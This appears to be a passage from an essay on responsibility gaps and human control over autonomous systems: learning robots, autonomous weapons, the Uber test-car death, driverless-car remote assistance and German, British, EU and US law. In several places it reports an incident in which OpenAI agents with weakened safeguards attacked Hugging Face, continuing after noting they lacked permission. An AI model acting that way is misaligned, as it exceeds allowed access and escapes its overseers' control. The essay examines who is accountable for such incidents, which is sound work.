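A lack of control is not always an excuse. Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random can be responsible for the harm it causes. That person could not control what the machine did, but could have left it switched off.

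### The responsibility gap

Matthias then supposes that the rover learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose later routes. It falls into a hole again, but this time no command from the technician sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control over the machine's action to be fairly held responsible for it.

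His next example is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The system learns by trial and error while carrying passengers, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works. Engineers may be able to prove that the average wait will approach the shortest possible, but not that a lift will collect any particular passenger on time.

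Adding a human supervisor does not always help. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame for a particular mistake than about responsibility for the risk of mistakes. A lift maker that knows how often its product fails can decide whether to sell it, warn customers and insure against claims. Matthias accepts that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Holding makers responsible for this risk solves much of the problem of compensation, but it does less to settle who is guilty when a machine kills someone.

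In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. He considered the programmers, who cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do; the commanding officer, whose orders do not fully determine its actions; and the weapon itself, which cannot suffer punishment. He objected that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

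Danaher has also described a "retribution gap". People who suffer harm usually want someone to punish, but when a robot caused the harm, there may be no suitable person. Compulsory insurance could pay the victims but would not satisfy that wish.

### Nyholm's reply

Nyholm agrees that robots can be agents of a limited kind. A driverless car pursues a goal, follows rules and defers to people who can stop it, but it cannot defend its actions or take responsibility for them. He compares it to a small child, who acts alone when playing with toys while a parent watches, but collaborates on the parent's project when raking leaves at the parent's request and under the parent's supervision. The car is more like the child raking leaves, because its passenger chooses the destination and designers and lawmakers set its rules.

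The person in charge can be responsible even if the other party does most of the work. In Nyholm's example, an adult starts and supervises a bank robbery in which a child carries the gun, and the adult is to blame. Nyholm therefore thinks the harder question is usually which person is responsible, not whether anyone is.

Companies have differed over who is responsible when an automated car crashes. When a Google test car hit a bus in February 2016, Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility". When a man died that May after his Tesla hit a truck in Autopilot mode, Tesla emphasised that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests looking at who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter too. For a Waymo car, most of these criteria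 point to the company, since the passenger does not supervise the driving and the remote agent sees the car only when it requests help.

"Collaboration" may be the wrong word for what a person and a car do. Two people walking together know they are doing so and adjust to each other's plans, but a car has no such understanding. Nyholm's conclusion about responsibility can still hold without the word. Someone who sends a trained dog after a stranger is responsible for the bite, even though the dog does not share the plan.

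A bigger weakness is how little supervision Nyholm requires. He counts engineers who monitor a car's performance and update its software as supervisors. An update after a crash shows who has to repair the fault, but not who could have prevented the crash. Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it. The Hugging Face attack falls between his cases, because OpenAI could have shut its agents down but did not notice in time what they were doing.

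### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control over an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the indirect reading was wrong. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Their actions made the accident much worse, but the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and its designers had left the operators without the information they needed. Early news reports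 concentrated on human error, meaning the operators' errors.

Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

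The rules for approving autopilots add to the problem because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Even if the handover itself causes a crash, the software has met its standard, and only the pilot is left to blame. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

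Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of the accidents only after investigators had spent months on inquiries and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects operators to be most exposed to blame just after a sudden, widely reported accident.

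### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph and was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

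Vasquez was looking down for much of the final approach, and police concluded that a television show was streaming on her phone. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

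Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish published her article before most of these events, and the outcome matches her concern that Vasquez would bear the criminal blame. But Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Her brakes worked, her task was clear, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to slow down or stop. It was reasonable to blame her for not watching the road.

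It is harder to justify blaming the operator so much more than the people who designed her job. Uber relied on one person for the uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier, and it had switched off a system that might have stopped the car when her attention lapsed. The operator and the company can both be at fault, but the criminal case dealt only with the operator.

Remote work could extend the moral crumple zone to people outside the vehicle. The Waymo agent in Michigan who answered "No" about the school bus is easy to identify, but responsibility for the question, the training and the time allowed for an answer is spread across a company.

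### Two conditions for human control

Campaigners and diplomats who want to keep people responsible for weapons often call for "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it for machines in general. They argued that putting a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no real control over the result. They also argued that a person can have control without being nearby or giving each command.

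Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, both in the actual situation and if things were different. If children are near a target and the commander would hold fire because of them, the system must detect the children and hold fire too. It must also be able to respond differently if they are not there.

A system can give correct results and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on pictures like those it had trained on, but would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

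The reasons that guide a machine's behavior need not be its operator's. For example, a robotaxi should follow traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. A machine can therefore be under human control without being an extension of the person using it.

Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The relevant choice may come long before the harm, as when a driver gets drunk and later causes a crash.

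Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the officers are responsible for its use. The officers accept that responsibility but, because they were poorly trained, overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, because nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
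|---|---|---|
| Goertz's manipulator | Met: the tongs follow the operator's hand, so they stop when the operator sees a reason to stop | Met by the operator |
| Waymo car and school bus | Failed: the car stopped for the bus, but drove on after a wrong answer | Probably met by people at Waymo, and perhaps partly by the agent |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Failed: agents continued after noting that they lacked permission | Probably met by people at OpenAI |

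In the Waymo case, the car and the agent have to count as one system. The car responded to the agent's answer, but the answer did not reflect that children were boarding a bus. The agent could understand that a wrong answer might send the car past the bus, but may have known little about how the software would use the answer. Waymo's managers knew more, because the company had already recalled its cars over school buses. Tracing therefore points mainly to the company, though the investigation into the cause is unfinished.

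In the Hugging Face case, tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver, also points to OpenAI. Its staff may not have foreseen this attack, but they had chosen to weaken the safeguards, and they were in a position to understand that agents told to break into software might do so outside the test.

In both cases people lost control but somebody could still be answerable, so losing control of a machine does not automatically create a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not specify how to divide blame among several people, and meeting both does not prevent wrongdoing. For example, a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it.

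### Remote driving in Germany

German law treats a remote driver much like a driver in the car. A five-year trial of remote driving on public roads began on 1 December 2025 in officially approved operating areas. The remote driver must be qualified, control the vehicle continuously and obey the traffic rules. If the link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

Under Germany's general road traffic law, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company, is liable for injuries and damage even if it did nothing wrong. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. A victim can therefore claim from the company without proving who made the mistake.

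A 2021 law created the role of technical supervisor for self-driving vehicles. The supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. These duties are lighter than a driver's, since the supervisor need not watch the vehicle all the time. The keeper is again liable even without fault.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how each approved self-driving vehicle drives. A person in the vehicle who could take over, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. The user-in-charge must be fit to drive and must take over when the vehicle gives a proper warning. They lose the immunity once the time allowed for the handover ends, and they remain responsible throughout for matters such as insurance.

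If nobody in the vehicle has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Under an earlier law, when a self-driving vehicle causes a crash, the insurer compensates the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act addresses the kind of unfairness Elish describes, but it would not have protected Vasquez, because the immunity covers approved self-driving vehicles and the safety driver of a test car is still its driver. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

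### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements come close to the first part of the tracing condition because they demand more than a stop button.

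The duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 does not cover all three cases in the table. The Act excludes military systems and leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle laws. A software agent is not high-risk just because it works for hours without supervision.

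Companies that break the rules can be fined, but the Act does not decide who compensates a victim. A separate EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. It makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without requiring the victim to prove negligence.

### Remote assistance in the United States

No US federal standard specifies what a remote assistant must be able to do. In a letter asking the federal road regulator to investigate (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Markey acknowledged that these workers may be an important safety backup but argued that they can also introduce new risks without proper oversight. His office says his planned bill would set standards for where they work, how much delay is allowed, what qualifications they need and what companies must report.

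Such a bill would regulate the operator's working conditions more than liability, which depends mostly on state law. Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences while the system is engaged. If a driverless car illegally passes a school bus, the company would therefore probably be responsible for the offence, rather than the remote agent. A victim seeking damages would still normally have to show that the company was negligent or its product defective.

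### Talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Under existing law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, and a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack can be prosecuted. These rules work less well for Sparrow's example, in which the commander neither intended nor could have foreseen the killings. Even if the state paid compensation, that would not settle who was guilty.

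Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They later gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement.

Negotiators have not yet agreed on binding rules for what an operator must be able to do. Many governments want to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and to limit where and for how long other weapons may operate. American policy instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean approving each target. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty that most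 of the others want.
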